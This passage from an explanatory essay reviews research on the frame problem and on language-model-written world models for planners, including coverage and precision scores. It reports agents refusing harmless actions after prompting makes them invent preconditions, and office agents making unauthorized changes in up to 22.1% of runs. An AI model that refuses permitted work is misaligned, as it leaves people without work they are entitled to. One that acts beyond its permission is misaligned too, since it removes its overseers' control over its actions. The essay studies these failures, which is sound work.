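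Prompts that asked for the preconditions first, or that broke the goal into parts, raised the accuracy of ten language models on the original questions by about 4 percentage points on average. They lowered accuracy on the paired questions by about 40 points, because the models now found conditions where there were none. An agent prompted this way might get the car to the car wash, but it might also refuse to tow a box across a rug even with clean wheels.

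Office agents have a related problem knowing where to stop. The prompt in *Task Success Is Not Enough* gave agents the starting state of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system, so they didn't lack facts. They still made unauthorized changes in 22.1% of runs where the item belonged to a series or thread, compared with 9.4% where it was largely standalone. These changes were separate actions the agents chose to take, such as commenting on a linked ticket after answering a customer's email. The figures therefore measure how often agents exceeded their permission, not how often they failed to foresee the effects of a permitted action.

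Researchers who design tests of side effects also have to decide which effects to count. Reading an item can have a side effect if it removes the option of changing the item later, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that recent tests look at actions that change something and treat reading as wasted effort at worst.

### When the language model writes the task model

One approach has a language model supply the knowledge and a formal planner do the reasoning, since the planner never miscopies a fact. Lu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, LLM+P, using GPT-5.4 to translate each cooking task into PDDL. The planner failed on all 100 tasks. They blame the translation for not capturing the implicit constraints, but this explanation seems incomplete. Leaving out a constraint usually gives a planner more plans to choose from, so a translation that ignored contamination should have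 led to unsafe plans rather than no plans.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) directly examined world models written by language models. Five language models wrote 410 formal models of games and social situations, specifying the players, states, actions, what each player can observe, and the probability of each outcome. For nine games, the researchers wrote a reference model for comparison. Each language model attempted each of these games three times, for a total of 135 attempts.

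A mechanical check tested whether each model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to 1. In the games, 134 of the 135 passed, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. To score the rest, Djaffal and colleagues matched up states and actions regardless of their names and compared what could happen in the first three moves. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the generated structure that the reference supports. The overall score combines them:

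F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

The average F1 was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. Djaffal and colleagues also scored models of open-ended situations, such as how to share scarce resources. These have no single correct model, so the researchers compared them with a list of expected features, which makes the two sets of scores only roughly comparable:

| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Open-ended: coverage | Open-ended: precision |
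|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

In the games, the main error was adding elements that the reference didn't have. In one bidding game, the instructions ruled out inventing bids, but Claude Opus 5 used four bid levels where the reference had two, and produced a model with 101 states. A planner using that model would be choosing among strategies that don't exist in the real game.

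In the open-ended situations, all the language models except Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem and left out most of the expected features. This is the more worrying result for an agent in a house, because a house has no rulebook listing what matters.

A correct model can score low because the comparison penalizes it for describing a situation in more or less detail than the reference does. When Djaffal and colleagues tried their scoring on ten handwritten models of toy environments, one that passed every other check scored only 0.68. Suppose the reference for the ring is the original model, which includes only positions, and a language model adds the rug and the correct effect of dirty wheels. The addition would lower the new model's precision, even though it could save the rug.

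The written model can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In one scenario, a personnel robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager. When the prompt placed the robot in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which it could go from evidence to action in two steps. With a different location label, Llama 3.3 wrote a 16-state process. Djaffal and colleagues haven't established which differences are unjustified, and they didn't measure how any of these models affect a planner's choices. They point out that measures of lost options depend on the written model, so side-effect penalties would have the same gaps.

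### Does background knowledge dissolve the frame problem?

One reason to think language models avoid these problems is that they need neither frame axioms nor a fixed vocabulary. Asked what happens if a television goes on top of an air duct, a language model can mention ventilation even though nobody wrote a rule about stuffiness. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gives language models the frame problem as a written prompt. Background knowledge does remove the omission that is hardest to fix, a missing word, which no STRIPS-style planner could do, at least while the agent is reasoning in text.

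But answering a question about a duct is easier than thinking of the duct while planning to move a television. The kitchen and car-wash results suggest that language models, like Dennett's robot R1, often have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. Philosophers can still argue about how an agent should decide what is relevant, but these agents' failures can be measured, and a reminder helps with some of them.

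A planner uses only the background knowledge that a person or program has written into its task model. Suppose the owner mentions the rug, and the language model replies that it will be careful. If it then writes a task model in which towing doesn't dirty the rug, the planner still returns four clockwise tows, as it did when a person made the same mistake.

The language model could review that plan before the robot moves and flag the dirty wheels. This would bring its background knowledge back in after the search, and the kitchen experiment suggests that such a review can catch many failures when the model has a list of what to look for. The model would also have to check the tow actions themselves against what it has learned about wheels and rugs.
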